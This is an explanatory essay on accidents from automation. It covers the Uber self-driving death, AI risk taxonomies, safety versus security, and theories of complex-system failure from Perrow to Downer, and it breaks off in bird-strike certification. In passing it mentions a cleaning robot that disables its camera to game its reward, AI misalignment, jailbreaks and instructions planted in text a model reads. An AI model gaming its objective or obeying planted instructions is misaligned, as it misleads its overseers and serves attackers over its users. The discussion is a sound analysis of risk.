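# Accidents from advanced automation: rare failures without intent to harm

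## What an accident is and how it differs from misuse

Advanced automation means machines and software that carry out tasks with little human direction. Examples include autopilots, driverless cars and AI agents, which are AI systems that use software tools to take actions over several steps. These systems sometimes cause serious harm that nobody intended. In early 2018, an Uber test car in self-driving mode hit and killed a pedestrian, though nobody at the company wanted this and no outsider had tampered with the car.

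The death was an accident, which is an unplanned event that causes harm nobody involved intended. If the car had stopped a metre short, the event would have been a near miss, an unplanned event that could have caused harm but did not. Misuse is harm done by someone who deliberately uses or attacks a system, such as a fraudster who sends synthetic audio of a familiar voice to trick people into revealing their passwords. Structural risk is harm that arises from competition, incentives or social change around a technology, rather than from a single faulty system or malicious person.

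In *Thinking About Risks From AI*, Remco Zwetsloot and Allan Dafoe (2019) added structural risk to the two categories most analysts already used, accident and misuse. They argued that both categories draw attention to the last step before the harm, where a person abused the tool or a system misbehaved. Their example of what this leaves out was the railways of 1914. The trains ran as intended and nobody misused them, but on one prominent and still disputed reading, their interlocking timetables forced governments into fast, all-or-nothing mobilisation and so helped to bring on the First World War.

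Zwetsloot and Dafoe tell the categories apart by imagining a change in one person's conduct. If a more careful engineer would have removed most of the danger, it makes sense to speak of an accident. If taking the tool away from one malicious user would have done so, it makes sense to speak of misuse. If the danger would stay about the same whichever individual behaved differently, its causes are structural. They compare structural causes to those of an avalanche, where it may be more useful to ask why the slope became so steep than what set the snow moving.

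The Uber crash also had structural causes. According to Zwetsloot and Dafoe, later investigations showed that the car had detected the victim early enough for its emergency brake to prevent the crash, although commentators had first blamed its vision software. Engineers had switched the brake off because they feared that jumpy braking would make the car look bad beside its competitors. They also felt pressure to impress a new chief executive who was reportedly thinking of cutting the self-driving unit. The death was still an accident because nobody intended it, but preventing similar accidents requires looking at these pressures as well as the software.

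### Other definitions in use

Machine-learning researchers had an earlier and narrower definition. Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016), in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, described accidents as unintended and harmful behaviour that may emerge from poor design of AI systems. In a broader wording, a designer has some objective in mind, perhaps only informally, and the system built for it produces "harmful and unexpected results". They sorted accidents by the point at which the design went wrong, and used an imaginary office-cleaning robot to explain the points:

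- The designer writes down the wrong objective. A robot rewarded for seeing no mess might switch off its own camera.
- The designer knows the right objective but cannot afford to check it often. Somebody would have to tell the robot whether each stray object is rubbish, and nobody has time to answer every such question.
- The objective is right and the training is inadequate. Cleaning habits that the robot learned in an office could be dangerous on a factory floor. This is a case of distribution shift, a difference between the data an AI model was trained on and the inputs it meets in use.

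*Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited* (2024) compares three problems from this taxonomy with real deployments to find what such frameworks do not adequately address. The Uber crash suggests one gap, because a framework built around technical design clearly covers a vision error but has no obvious place for anxious engineers disabling a working brake. The word "unexpected" is also a problem, because engineers sometimes foresee a harm they do not want and take the risk anyway.

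*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), a more recent Google DeepMind paper that Dafoe co-wrote, divides risks into four categories. It keeps misuse and structural risks, and splits most of what used to count as accidents into mistakes and misalignment. In a mistake, the AI system causes harm without knowing that it will. In the paper's example, an agent running a power grid burns out a line because it doesn't know that the line needs maintenance. In misalignment, the system knowingly causes harm that its developer did not intend. "Knowingly" here is broad enough to include biases that the system picked up in training. Mistakes and misalignment are hard to tell apart in practice, because an agent that oversteps its limits while pursuing an assigned task could fall into either category, depending on what one thinks it knew.

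Shah and colleagues set mistakes aside because they consider severe harm from them much less likely than from misuse or misalignment. They reserve "severe" for events that significantly harm humanity, so their judgement does not cover crashes and power cuts.

Governments need definitions that let them count events, and the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a body of mostly wealthy countries, has published two. Its paper *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms* (Perset and Aranda, 2024) defines an AI incident as an event, circumstance or series of events in which an AI system's development, use or malfunction directly or indirectly harms people's health, the running of critical infrastructure, human or other legally protected rights, or property, communities or the environment. It defines an AI hazard as an event or circumstance that could plausibly lead to an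 incident, including a near miss.

Neither definition depends on intent. "Use" expressly covers deliberate misuse, so a voice-cloning fraud and a driverless-car crash are both incidents, and a count of AI incidents includes more than accidents. The definitions are still in use. The OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* repeats them for its running collection of news reports, and an OECD analysis (2026) sorts media-reported events under the same two terms.

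### Why accidents need their own methods

Engineers use different tools to guard against accidents than to guard against attacks, and an example from computer networking shows why. In *AI Safety vs. AI Security*, Lin, Sun and Shroff (2025) imagine Alice sending Bob a message *m* over a noisy line, along with a checksum, a short number *S* = CRC(*m*) that anyone can compute from the message by a public rule. Bob receives a message *m′*, computes CRC(*m′*) and compares the result with *S*. If noise has altered the message, the two numbers will almost certainly differ.

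The checksum does not protect against an intruder, because she can write a new message, compute its checksum by the same public rule and send both. To detect this, Alice needs a message authentication code, *S* = MAC(*m*, *k*), which nobody can produce without the secret key *k*. Noise never recomputes the checksum, because it has no intent to deceive. Similarly, a bird does not look for the weakest part of a jet engine, and a storm does not change course because an airport has improved its drainage.

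Because of this difference, past records are more useful for predicting accidents than attacks. Qi, Huang and colleagues (2024) point out in *AI Risk Management Should Incorporate Both Safety and Security* that accident risks stay fairly stable once engineers have identified them, so a large enough record gives reasonable estimates of how often each common fault will recur, though a rare and unforeseen event can still upset the estimate. Attackers, however, keep changing their methods, and one who has learned how to trigger a failure may be able to cause it every time, even if it would happen by chance only once in a million uses. Security engineers therefore tend to plan for the worst case, while safety engineers can base much of their work on how often failures occur.

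A safeguard can reduce accidents without preventing misuse. Qi and colleagues note that the training and filtering developers apply to language models reduce accidental harm, even though determined users get around them with jailbreaks, which are prompts written to defeat the safeguards. A successful jailbreak is therefore weak evidence that the safeguard fails ordinary users.

Shah and colleagues trust standard safety engineering, such as testing, to deal with mistakes. They also recommend staged release, automatic checks on an AI system's actions, and keeping AI out of situations where the stakes are extreme. This approach depends on stability, because a record of past failures is a good guide only while the system and its operating domain (the conditions in which it is designed to work) stay much the same. If a developer retrains the model or sells it to a new kind of customer, the old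 failure rate may be misleading even without an attacker.

### Why rare failures matter

Perset and Aranda treat risk as a function of how probable an event is and how severe its consequences would be. For a system in mass use it helps to split the probability into a chance per use and a number of uses:

**expected harm = *p* × *n* × *h***

Here *p* is the chance of failure per use, *n* is the number of uses and *h* is the average harm per failure. Safety engineers call *n* the exposure, which might be measured in miles for a car or flight hours for an aircraft.

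Suppose a software agent has a fault that occurs in 1 of every 100,000 tasks, and its customers give it 10 million tasks a day. It would fail 100 times a day on average, but few customers would notice. Someone who gave the agent 20 tasks a day would encounter the fault about once in 14 years. A tester who ran 1,000 tasks would have a 99% chance of never seeing it, which is part of why it takes so many trials to show that a failure is rare.

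How serious 100 failures a day are depends on *h*. If each wastes $10 worth of someone's time, the daily loss is $1,000. If one failure in every hundred destroys records worth $50,000, the expected loss rises to about $51,000 a day, and nearly all of it comes from an event that happens once in 10 million tasks. Such an event is probably an edge case, a rare input or situation at or beyond the limits of what the designers planned and tested for.

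An average also doesn't show whether failures are spread out or happen all at once. A fault that spoiled all 10 million tasks on one day in every 100,000, or about once in 274 years, would give the same average of 100 failures a day. Engineers call it a common-cause failure when several parts or copies fail at once for the same reason. A company that can easily handle 100 scattered errors every day might not survive a day when all its copies fail together.

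### The dispute over the word

Some people who work on AI risk want to drop the term "accident", or at least to stop pairing it with "misuse". The AI researcher David Krueger made this case about existential risks, meaning threats to humanity's survival, in *Why I hate the "accident vs. misuse" AI x-risk dichotomy* (2023). He argued that calling a disaster an accident absolves the people who built and released the technology, when "they should have known better" and some of them almost certainly did. He also objected to "misuse", because it suggests that someone meant to do harm, and almost nobody wants to destroy the world. He expects most of the danger to come from people who accept some risk to everyone in return for a large benefit to themselves, which he regards as a structural problem, like climate change.

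Much of the discussion under the post was about whether the word "accident" excuses anyone. Rohin Shah, a Google DeepMind researcher, replied to Krueger that people call the Boeing 737 MAX crashes accidents and still blame Boeing for them. He thought "structural" was the word that excuses people, because it implies that no particular person or firm was at fault. He did grant that "accident" sounds blameless when the subject is not a released product. Steven Byrnes cited President Carter's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island, the American nuclear plant, which assigned plenty of blame despite having "accident" in its name. Erich Grunewald added that people in aviation use "accident" for any event leading to loss, however seriously manufacturers take the risk.

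Another commenter, Olivier Coutu, reported that road-safety specialists are moving away from "accident" because it suggests that no one is at fault. Proposed substitutes also have problems. Rob Bensinger doubted that "recklessness" would reach its audience, because researchers who don't feel reckless at work would assume the warning was meant for someone else.

The replies are more convincing about the word "accident" itself. Defining an accident by intent settles only whether anybody wanted the harm, and investigators and courts can still consider negligence. Krueger later wrote that his main objection was to the dichotomy between accident and misuse, and that objection is stronger. Byrnes came to agree with it for AI that could end humanity. He gave the example of two countries whose AI systems kill everyone during a war, though each system does roughly what its generals asked and neither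 side need be a "bad actor". The disabled brake at Uber is a smaller example, because the death there was an accident but calling it one does little to explain it.

### Mixed cases

Intent and malfunction often occur in the same chain of events. An attacker who takes over a driverless car can make it crash, so a security breach causes the kind of harm that safety engineers try to prevent. Lin and colleagues also describe the reverse, in which a safety flaw creates a security risk. If a language model trusts its input too readily, attackers can exploit it by planting instructions in the text it reads. Other users are only partly hostile, and their purpose is hard to call an attack. Qi and colleagues mention people who feed a chatbot provocative input out of curiosity or for fun, as happened with Microsoft's Tay.

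Harm can also occur when a system works correctly on wrong records. *When AI Fails, What Actually Failed?* (Santoro, 2026) distinguishes imperfect information from imperfect systems, using a missile strike as its main example. According to the paper, an American Tomahawk hit a girls' school in Minab, Iran, in February 2026 and killed 165 people. A preliminary military investigation traced the strike to a Defense Intelligence Agency database that still listed the school as a military facility, a label at least ten years out of date. A human analyst using the same database would have made the same error, so a better algorithm would not have helped. The strike is also hard to classify as an accident, because those who fired the missile meant to destroy something, though on this account they did not intend to kill schoolchildren.

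Santoro gives a hypothetical case of bad inference in which fighters unlawfully use one civilian vehicle and a targeting system then classes every similar vehicle as a legitimate target. The observation is accurate, but no human analyst would generalise from it this way. Wrong records require verification and more frequent updates, while wrong inference requires more testing before release and a harder look at whether the technology is ready for the job.

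The line is less clear in his civilian example, an Epic Systems model that is supposed to warn hospitals of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. A 2021 study found that it missed about two-thirds of sepsis cases at Michigan Medicine, a university hospital system. Santoro blames the hospital's records, which were incomplete and kept some entries in fields the model could not parse. But hospital records are often untidy, so one could equally blame the model for working only on tidy ones. His division also assumes that investigators can find the fault in one place, whereas the sociologist Charles Perrow described "normal accidents", which arise from the way a system's parts interact.

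## Theories of how complex systems fail

Perrow developed his theory of normal accidents after a reactor partly melted down on 28 March 1979 at the Three Mile Island nuclear power plant in Pennsylvania. It was the most serious accident in the history of American commercial nuclear power, though the small release of radiation had no detectable effect on health, according to the *Backgrounder on the Three Mile Island Accident* from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which licenses American reactors. The industry responded with a new training programme and better equipment. In *Normal Accident at Three Mile Island*, Perrow considered these steps useful but minor. His later summary, which appears in *High reliability organizations* (2019), was that "the system caused the accident, not the operators".

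### Three Mile Island step by step

The plant's primary water loop carried heat away from the reactor, and its secondary loop used that heat to make steam for a turbine. The trouble began in the secondary loop.

1. Moisture leaking from a blocked filter tripped some valves and cut off the feedwater, the water supply to the secondary loop. Two seconds into the accident, the safety system had already shut down the turbine, according to Three Mile Island Alert's *The Nuclear Accident at Three Mile Island*.
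2. Emergency feedwater pumps started, but valves in their pipes were closed, and tags on the control panel covered the lights that showed this. The operators took about eight minutes to notice and open the valves, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Nuclear Plant Accidents*.
3. Meanwhile the water in the primary loop heated up and expanded. Pressure rose to 2,255 pounds per square inch, 100 more than normal, and a relief valve opened as its designers intended.
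4. The relief valve should have closed once the pressure fell, but it stuck open. Instruments in the control room indicated that it was closed, as the NRC explains, so the staff did not know that they were losing coolant.
5. The operators cut back the pumps that were forcing water into the reactor. Their training told them to do this, and pockets of steam were giving them misleading readings.
6. The valve stayed open for 2 hours and 22 minutes. In the first 100 minutes about 32,000 gallons escaped, over a third of what the reactor's cooling system could hold.

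More than half of the core melted. Perrow thinks all of it could have melted if someone who arrived about two hours into the accident had not worked out what was wrong. According to Three Mile Island Alert, the accident would have been a minor inconvenience if the valve had closed, if the operators had realised it was open, or if they had left the pumps running.

In *Accidents, Normal*, an encyclopedia entry on his theory, Perrow describes an accident involving four failures. Three had happened before, and the fourth was in a newly installed safety device. He argues that the operators could easily have handled any one of them alone, but nobody had foreseen how the four would interact.

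### Complexity and coupling

Perrow's explanation relies on two properties of a system. The first is interactive complexity, the degree to which parts of the system can affect each other in ways that are unplanned and hard to see. A chemical plant has a lot of it because engineers use waste heat from one process to warm another, so a fault can appear somewhere unexpected. Perrow calls the opposite kind of system linear. An assembly line is linear because a breakdown in the middle does not interact in a surprising way with one near the end.

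The other property is tight coupling, the condition in which one event leads to the next quickly, with little slack to stop it. A dam is linear but tightly coupled. Everyone understands what is happening when it gives way, but nobody can pause the flood. A university is complex but loosely coupled, since a colleague can cover for an absent teacher and a dean can reverse a bad decision. Perrow combined the two properties in a grid:

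| | Linear interactions | Complex interactions |
|---|---|---|
| **Tight coupling** | Dams, rail transport | Nuclear plants, chemical plants, aircraft |
| **Loose coupling** | Most manufacturing, the post office | Universities, research firms |

He expects normal accidents in the top right cell. Complexity lets small failures combine in ways that confuse the operators, and tight coupling lets the damage spread before they understand what is happening. None of the failures has to be unusual. The sociologist Downer (2010), in *Anatomy of a Disaster*, points out that a given coincidence may be a billion-to-one event, but a system with millions of interacting parts has billions of possible coincidences. If a plant had a billion of them, each with a one-in-a-billion chance of occurring in a given year, it would have one a year on average. Nobody can count the possible coincidences in a real system,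 so this is a reason to expect surprises, but it can't be used to calculate how many.

Perrow uses "normal" to mean inescapable, not common. He believes that accidents from the failure of a single component are far more frequent, and preventable. He does not count the Challenger space shuttle disaster, Chernobyl or the 1984 gas leak at Bhopal in India as normal accidents, because people made large and avoidable mistakes in each case.

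The Bhopal disaster led Charles Perrow to extend his normal accident theory. The leak killed between 4,000 and 10,000 people, yet hundreds of plants with similar potential had run for decades without such a disaster. A release becomes a catastrophe only with the right wind, a population close by and no warning. After Bhopal, the US government calculated that 17 releases with the same potential had occurred in the United States in 20 years without these other conditions. Near misses can therefore be much more common than disasters.

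Perrow's remedies follow from the grid. He distrusts extra safeguards, because every added device is another part that can interact with the rest. The updated edition of his 1984 book, *Normal Accidents*, gives the example of Chernobyl, where tests of a new safety system helped cause the meltdown. He prefers to make systems simpler and give them more slack, as air traffic controllers did when they introduced separation rules and narrow routes. If a system could kill hundreds of people at once and cannot be redesigned this way, he recommends cutting it back sharply or abandoning it.

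### Whether anyone can test Perrow's theory

The sociologist Andrew Hopkins has been one of Perrow's most persistent critics. In *The limits of normal accident theory*, he objects that the theory covers very few accidents, that its terms are too poorly defined to show which ones, and that some of its central claims appear to be wrong. He also argues that attempts to expand it with ideas about power and group interests have replaced it with a different theory.

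The complaint about definitions is justified. Perrow's chart lists assembly lines as loosely coupled, but Downer, who is sympathetic to the theory, calls them tightly coupled because a single stoppage halts the whole line. If two informed readers can disagree about whether the same system is loosely or tightly coupled, almost any accident record can be made to fit the theory. Failures are also hard to count. Perrow found four at Three Mile Island, whereas the NRC's *IE Bulletin 79-05A* (1979), issued eight days after the accident began, identified six potential human, design and mechanical failures.

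Hopkins has also questioned whether Three Mile Island was a normal accident. Perrow's account is consistent with this doubt, because if three of the four failures had happened before, a company that paid more attention to earlier problems might have prevented the accident.

Downer replies that a normal accident is an ideal type, which can be useful even when real cases fit it imperfectly. He also sees nothing wrong with a theory that covers only a small class of accidents, provided that other theories cover the rest. This is a reasonable defence of the claim that normal accidents exist, but an engineer still could not use the grid to work out how often a particular plant will fail.

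### Organisations with unusually good records

While Perrow was explaining why some systems must eventually fail, a group centred on the University of California at Berkeley was studying organisations that apparently failed rarely, despite being expected to fail often. The group included Todd La Porte, Gene Rochlin and Karlene Roberts, and the organisational psychologist Karl Weick developed related ideas. Their work became known as high-reliability theory.

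Perrow doubted that one organisation could combine the central and local control that a complex, tightly coupled system needs. Tight coupling requires central control because events move fast and only the people at the top can see the whole system, but complexity requires local control because only the people next to the equipment can make sense of a small, odd failure.

Rochlin, La Porte and Roberts (1987), in *The Self-Designing High-Reliability Organization*, described how aircraft carriers run flight operations safely. These operations are so complicated that no one on or off the ship can know every task and its place in the sequence, so the crew divides the work among small groups. The researchers expected a steep military hierarchy that followed procedure strictly, and were surprised by how flexible the crew was from day to day. Even a junior sailor who sees a hazard on the deck can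 stop flight operations without asking a superior. Several people also watch the same landing, so if one person makes a mistake, another will probably catch it.

La Porte and Paula Consolini found a similar pattern in air traffic control. When traffic became heavy, colleagues gathered round the controller on duty to look for anything he might miss, and knowledge counted for more than rank. Weick's explanation was that people who share the same training, stories and assumptions can make decisions separately and still act in a coordinated way. He thought stories and simulations were especially important where people can't rely on trial and error because they might not get another chance after the first serious error.

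The main weakness of this research is its choice of subjects. The researchers looked for organisations with good records, so they could not tell whether less reliable ones had the same habits. *Organizing for Reliability* adds that they studied only parts of organisations. For example, flight operations are a small share of the work on an aircraft carrier, which also has to feed and house about six thousand people.

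Good habits can also disappear quickly. APSF (2003), the newsletter of an American foundation for anaesthesia patient safety, gives the example of the submarine USS Greeneville, which surfaced under a Japanese fishing training vessel in 2001, killing nine people. Two crew members did not question their commanding officer, although their jobs required it, and the submarine went from reliable to unreliable within hours.

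The political scientist Scott Sagan compared the two schools using the history of American nuclear weapons. According to *A Limit to Safety* (2023), from the United Nations' disarmament research institute (UNIDIR), high-reliability theorists think that good organisation can make even extremely hazardous technology extremely safe, while Perrow's followers think that serious accidents are inevitable in complex, high-technology systems. Nuclear weapons seemed likely to support the high-reliability theorists, since the forces that handled them were disciplined and well funded and had never set one off by accident.

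In *The Limits of Safety*, Sagan examined episodes such as the Cuban missile crisis and the 1968 crash of a B-52 bomber near Thule air base in Greenland. The bomber was carrying four hydrogen bombs, none of which produced a nuclear explosion. It was there as a backup for the base's missile-warning radar. If the radar went silent, the crew could report whether the base had been attacked. This precaution against false alarms also created a new way to cause one. Sagan noticed that if the bomber had crashed onto the base and its bombs had detonated, the radar and the backup would have gone silent together, exactly as in a Soviet attack.

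In a conference abstract, *Limits of safety*, Sagan gave three general reasons for pessimism. Redundant safety devices often hide common-cause failures, tight coupling lets failures spread quickly, and members' own interests limit what an organisation learns from accidents. Perrow welcomed the result and reported that Sagan had found high-reliability theory inadequate.

The evidence is hard to interpret because an optimist can treat every near miss as a case where the safeguards worked, and a pessimist can treat the same event as luck. UNIDIR warns against taking comfort from the absence of a nuclear detonation in populated areas since 1945, and compares such comfort to that of a turkey that expects to be fed on Thanksgiving because it was fed every day before. The warning is sound, but it does not show that a detonation is inevitable. Sagan's cases are more convincing evidence about learning,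 because they show organisations drawing the wrong lessons from their own near misses. Downer thinks people exaggerate the conflict between the schools, since good organisation could prevent many ordinary accidents and still leave some normal accidents.

### Accidents in which nothing breaks

The engineer Nancy Leveson and her group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology reject both positions. Their paper *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* argues that high-reliability theory oversimplifies the problem and that some of its advice could even lead to accidents. It also finds Perrow "unnecessarily pessimistic". Leveson's *STPA Handbook* starts from the premise that parts can interact unsafely even when none of them has failed. Making each part more reliable would not prevent such an accident.

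NASA's Mars Polar Lander, lost in December 1999, is the standard example. Thomas (2025), in *Developing STPA Scenarios*, gives the sequence:

1. The lander's legs unfolded during the descent, as planned.
2. The movement shook the sensors in its feet, by an amount within the design specification.
3. The sensors sent a momentary signal to the computer, as required.
4. The computer shut down the descent engines, as specified.
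5. The lander fell and hit the surface at 50 miles an hour.

The lander sent no data on its way down, so this is the explanation that investigators judged most probable, not something they observed.

Leveson treats such an accident as a failure of control. In her account, a controller, which may be a person or a computer, sends commands to a process and receives feedback from it. The controller chooses its commands using a process model, its record or belief about the state of the process. Accidents often occur when this model is wrong. The lander's computer shut down the engines because its process model showed the craft on the ground, where that command would have been correct.

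Thomas (2013), in *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis*, lists four kinds of hazardous control action. They are easiest to follow for a lander's braking engines:

- **A command needed for safety is missing.** The computer never fires the engines.
- **The controller gives an unsafe command.** The computer fires the engines after landing and tips the craft over.
- **The command comes too early or too late.** The computer fires the engines when there is no longer time to slow down.
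- **The action stops too soon or lasts too long.** The computer cuts the engines in mid-air, as the Mars Polar Lander's apparently did.

In Leveson's method, System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), analysts use this list before anything has gone wrong. They draw the control loops, check every command against the four possibilities, and look for causes such as delayed feedback, inaccurate measurements or conflicting orders from another controller. Then they write rules to prevent them. For the lander, one rule would be to ignore the foot sensors until the craft was close to the ground. The analysts do not need to know how often any part fails, which helps with software because a program can meet its specification exactly and still cause a crash.

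One difficulty with the theory is that almost any accident fits it. *Applying Systems Thinking to System Safety Requirements* describes even the Challenger disaster as a failure to control the release of gas, although a seal in one of the booster rockets had plainly failed. If a leaking seal is a control problem, it is hard to imagine an accident that would count against the theory. The lander accident could also be described in an older way, as the result of a wrong specification.

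Leveson's supporters can fairly reply that STPA is a tool and should be judged by whether analysts who use it find hazards that others miss. But the method still depends on someone thinking of the right scenario, and it does not show how likely that scenario is.

### Safeguards that fail together

The best-known picture of an accident is the British psychologist James Reason's row of Swiss cheese slices. Each slice is a safeguard, and its holes are weaknesses. A later slice usually blocks whatever gets through an earlier one, and harm occurs when the holes line up. Reason distinguished active failures, which are mistakes by people at the controls, from latent conditions, which are weaknesses left by designers and managers that may do no damage for years.

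Aloha Airlines Flight 243 shows how this can happen. On 28 April 1988 a Boeing 737 flying from Hilo to Honolulu lost about 18 feet of its upper fuselage at 24,000 feet. The rush of air swept a flight attendant out of the cabin, and eight other people suffered serious injuries, but the pilots landed the aircraft. Its skin consisted of overlapping metal sheets held together by glue and rivets. The glue had come apart in places, which put extra load on the rivets, and small cracks beside many of them had joined into a long one. The account in the FAA's *Boeing 737-200*, from the American aviation regulator, includes at least five safeguards that did not work:

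- **Design.** Metal straps divided the skin into small panels and should have stopped a tear from spreading. Some of the straps on 737s had come unglued, and the linked cracks ran past them.
- **Warnings from the manufacturer.** Boeing knew of corrosion in these joints by 1970 and told airlines in 1972 to inspect for it. By 1987 its advice was an alert that covered all the joints at risk.
- **The regulator's order.** In 1987 the FAA made inspections compulsory only for the two joints it thought most likely to crack. The joint that failed was one of the others.
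- **The airline's inspections.** Aloha divided its major check into 52 packages and did parts of them overnight, when everyone knew that the aircraft had to fly the next day. Its staff also missed detectable cracks in a joint that the order did cover.
- **Checks before flight.** The first officer walked round the aircraft before dawn and saw nothing unusual. A passenger noticed a crack as she boarded and told nobody until after the accident.

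One of the latent conditions was that Aloha let its aircraft make more flights between major checks than Boeing intended, even though its interval in flight hours was shorter. Aloha did the check every 15,000 hours, and Boeing recommended every 20,000. But fuselage cracks depend mainly on the number of flights, because each flight pressurises the cabin once, and Aloha's flights were very short. The aircraft had made 89,680 flights in 35,496 hours, about 24 minutes each. At that rate, 15,000 hours is roughly 38,000 flights. Boeing had assumed about half as many flights per hour, so its interval came to about 25,000 flights.

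The Swiss cheese model is less useful for judging how safe a system is. Suppose four safeguards each miss one dangerous fault in ten. If they fail independently, one fault in 10,000 gets past all four, but if a single mistake disables three of them, one in ten does.

This is close to what happened with the 737, where confidence in one safeguard led planners to omit another. When the FAA's rules led to a programme of extra inspections for older aircraft, the planners left out the thin fuselage skin because they were confident that the straps would stop any tear and that the resulting flap would be obvious. Reason's picture makes it easy to describe the holes in a system's defences after an accident, but it does not show an inspector where the next ones are or which of them have the same cause.

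### Warnings that come to seem normal

American accident investigators found swollen skin, popped rivets and flaking paint along the joints of almost every 737 in Aloha Airlines' fleet. They concluded that pilots and maintenance staff had come to accept "the classic signs of on-going corrosion damage as a normal operating condition".

The sociologist Diane Vaughan called this process the normalisation of deviance in her 1996 study of the Challenger launch. Rubber rings sealed the joints of the shuttle's booster rockets, and the designers assumed that hot gas would not damage them. When a ring came back scorched from an early flight, engineers analysed the damage, found that some margin remained and classed it as an acceptable risk. They then judged later damage against this new standard instead of the original one. In January 1986 NASA launched Challenger in unusually cold weather, a seal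 failed, and all seven people aboard died.

Vaughan found that the engineers and managers had mostly followed the rules. Each decision looked reasonable compared with the one before it, and nobody had to knowingly cut corners. Her account implies that punishing rule-breakers would achieve little. Having outsiders compare current practice with the original standard would be more useful, because they have not got used to the damage.

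Tolerating a departure from the rules is often correct. Engineers learn from experience that some standards are stricter than necessary, and an organisation that stopped work at every irregularity could not operate. Perrow points out that investigators who find conditions A and B after an accident tend to blame them, but no one looks at the plants that had A and B and no accident. He describes how inspectors declared a Union Carbide plant in West Virginia very safe shortly before a gas leak, then returned afterwards and called it an accident waiting to happen. Without comparison cases, it's hard to tell normalised deviance from ordinary learning until something goes wrong.

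### Reasonable beliefs that prove false

Downer goes further, arguing that there may be no recognisable warning to miss, because engineering knowledge always rests on theories and simplified tests. He calls an accident "epistemic" if it happens because a technical assumption proves false even though people had good reasons to hold it. His main case is Aloha Airlines Flight 243.

Boeing's engineers had pressurised and depressurised half of a 737 fuselage 150,000 times, twice the number of flights in its planned life, and found no major cracks. They had also driven two 15-inch blades through a pressurised section, because they expected the largest tears to come from broken engine parts. The skin flapped open and released the pressure safely, as intended.

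Yet the fuselage of the Flight 243 aircraft tore open after 89,680 flights, about 60% of the number in the test. The test fuselage was new, properly glued and kept in a dry building, while the Aloha aircraft was 19 years old and poorly glued, and had operated in warm, salty air. Engineers had to choose which conditions to reproduce, and they relied on the same theory of metal fatigue that the test was supposed to check. Downer has made a similar argument about tests in which engineers fire birds into jet engines.

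Epistemic accidents are more likely to recur than Perrow's normal accidents, but engineers can learn more from them about preventing the next one. The exact coincidence at Three Mile Island would probably never happen again, and engineers learned little about valves from it. A false belief about metal affects every aircraft of the same design, so the accident will probably happen again until somebody finds the cause. After a de Havilland Comet airliner broke up over the sea in 1954, investigators did not discover that its square windows were concentrating stress, and another Comet was lost less than three months later. Once engineers find the cause, they can correct the design or the inspections for the whole fleet.

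Downer also expects more of these accidents in highly innovative systems, so he approves of the aviation industry's slowness to replace aluminium with composites. Perrow, by contrast, lists exotic new materials among the things that make modern aircraft safe. In his later book *Rational Accidents*, Downer argues that tests and models alone should not be able to deliver the near-perfect reliability that people expect of the most dangerous technologies, and he examines civil aviation to understand the problem.

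The official findings count against his reading of Aloha 243. The National Transportation Safety Board's *Aloha Airlines, Flight 243, Boeing 737-200, N73711* names the airline's failure to detect the damage as the probable cause. The contributing factors it lists include poor supervision by Aloha's managers, the FAA's narrow inspection order and the lack of a permanent repair for joints that had caused problems since production. The board split 4–1, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Probers Blame Aloha Airline in Fatal Accident*. Boeing had evaluated Aloha's maintenance and warned the airline about the deteriorated condition of its most-flown 737s.

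Downer answers that American accident reports conventionally assign blame, and that Aloha said it had met the FAA's requirements. He also says the case is only an illustration. He argues that if even the best knowledge contains some error, and some errors cause accidents, then epistemic accidents must exist regardless of what caused the Aloha accident.

Downer's argument is hard to fault, but it leaves open how common epistemic accidents are. Aloha 243 seems to have involved two false beliefs. Tests and years of service supported the belief that the straps would stop a tear, so this part of the accident fits Downer's definition well. But there was already evidence before the accident against the belief that the airline's inspections were good enough. The distinction also matters for blame, since Downer admits that companies could call an accident epistemic to avoid responsibility, and he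 has no simple rule for telling when they would be right.

### Predictions and remedies

| Theory | What it predicts | What remedy it implies |
|---|---|---|
| **Normal accidents** (Perrow) | Systems that are both complex and tightly coupled will sometimes fail through unforeseen combinations of small faults, however well people run them. | Make the system simpler and add slack. Cut back or abandon it if a failure could be catastrophic and redesign is impossible. |
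| **High reliability** (La Porte, Rochlin, Roberts, Weick) | Organisations with constant training, overlapping checks and flexible authority can run hazardous systems with very few accidents. | Train continually, let the people closest to a problem act on it, and reward those who report errors. |
| **Layered defences** (Reason) | Accidents occur when weaknesses in several safeguards line up, and many of those weaknesses are years old. | Look for latent weaknesses in design and management, and keep safeguards independent of each other. |
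| **Normalisation of deviance** (Vaughan) | Groups under pressure to keep working will gradually accept warning signs that have not yet led to harm. | Have outsiders compare current practice with the original standard, and require fresh evidence before relaxing it. |
| **Failures of control** (Leveson) | Accidents can occur with every part working as specified, often because a controller has a wrong model of the process. | Examine each command for the four kinds of unsafe action, and build limits into the design before use. |
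| **Epistemic accidents** (Downer) | Some well-tested beliefs will prove false, especially in new designs, and the same accident will recur until someone finds the error. | Change designs slowly, investigate every failure thoroughly and correct all systems that rest on the same belief. |

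## What engine tests and crash investigations show about bird strikes

Birds are one of the oldest hazards in aviation, and engineers know a lot about them. Airliners mostly meet birds near airports, so airport staff try to frighten them away with plastic hawks, rubber snakes and recorded distress calls. Downer (2009) describes in *Epistemological Chicken* how the birds get used to the noise and nest in the scarecrows. A grille over the front of the engine would not work either, because one strong enough to stop a bird would block too much air and might break up and fall into the blades. The engine therefore has to take in the bird and keep running, or at least stop without doing further harm.

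Regulators have set standards for bird strikes since the 1960s, and investigators have studied the accidents that happened anyway. Comparing the standards with the accidents shows how well engineers can prepare for a rare failure they already know about.

### How engineers fire birds into an engine

A regulator must certify that the design of a new type of jet engine meets set safety requirements. For the bird tests, engineers mount the engine on an outdoor stand, run it at high power and shoot dead birds into it with a compressed-air cannon. The FAA prefers freshly killed birds because a frozen bird that was badly thawed could contain ice. Manufacturers may also use other objects if the agency accepts them.

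The current American rule is 14 CFR 33.76, which appears in eCFR's *Bird ingestion*. The number and weight of the birds depend on the area of the engine's inlet. For an inlet of 1.35 to 2.5 square metres, the size on the Airbus A320 that landed in the Hudson River in 2009, the main tests are these:

| Test | Birds | Conditions | What the engine must do |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Single large bird** | One of 2.75 kg | 200 knots, full take-off power | Avoid a dangerous failure, though it may stop working |
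| **Medium flock** | One of 1.15 kg and three to five of 0.70 kg | Most damaging normal speed below 1,500 feet, full take-off power | Lose no more than 25% of its thrust and run for 20 minutes |
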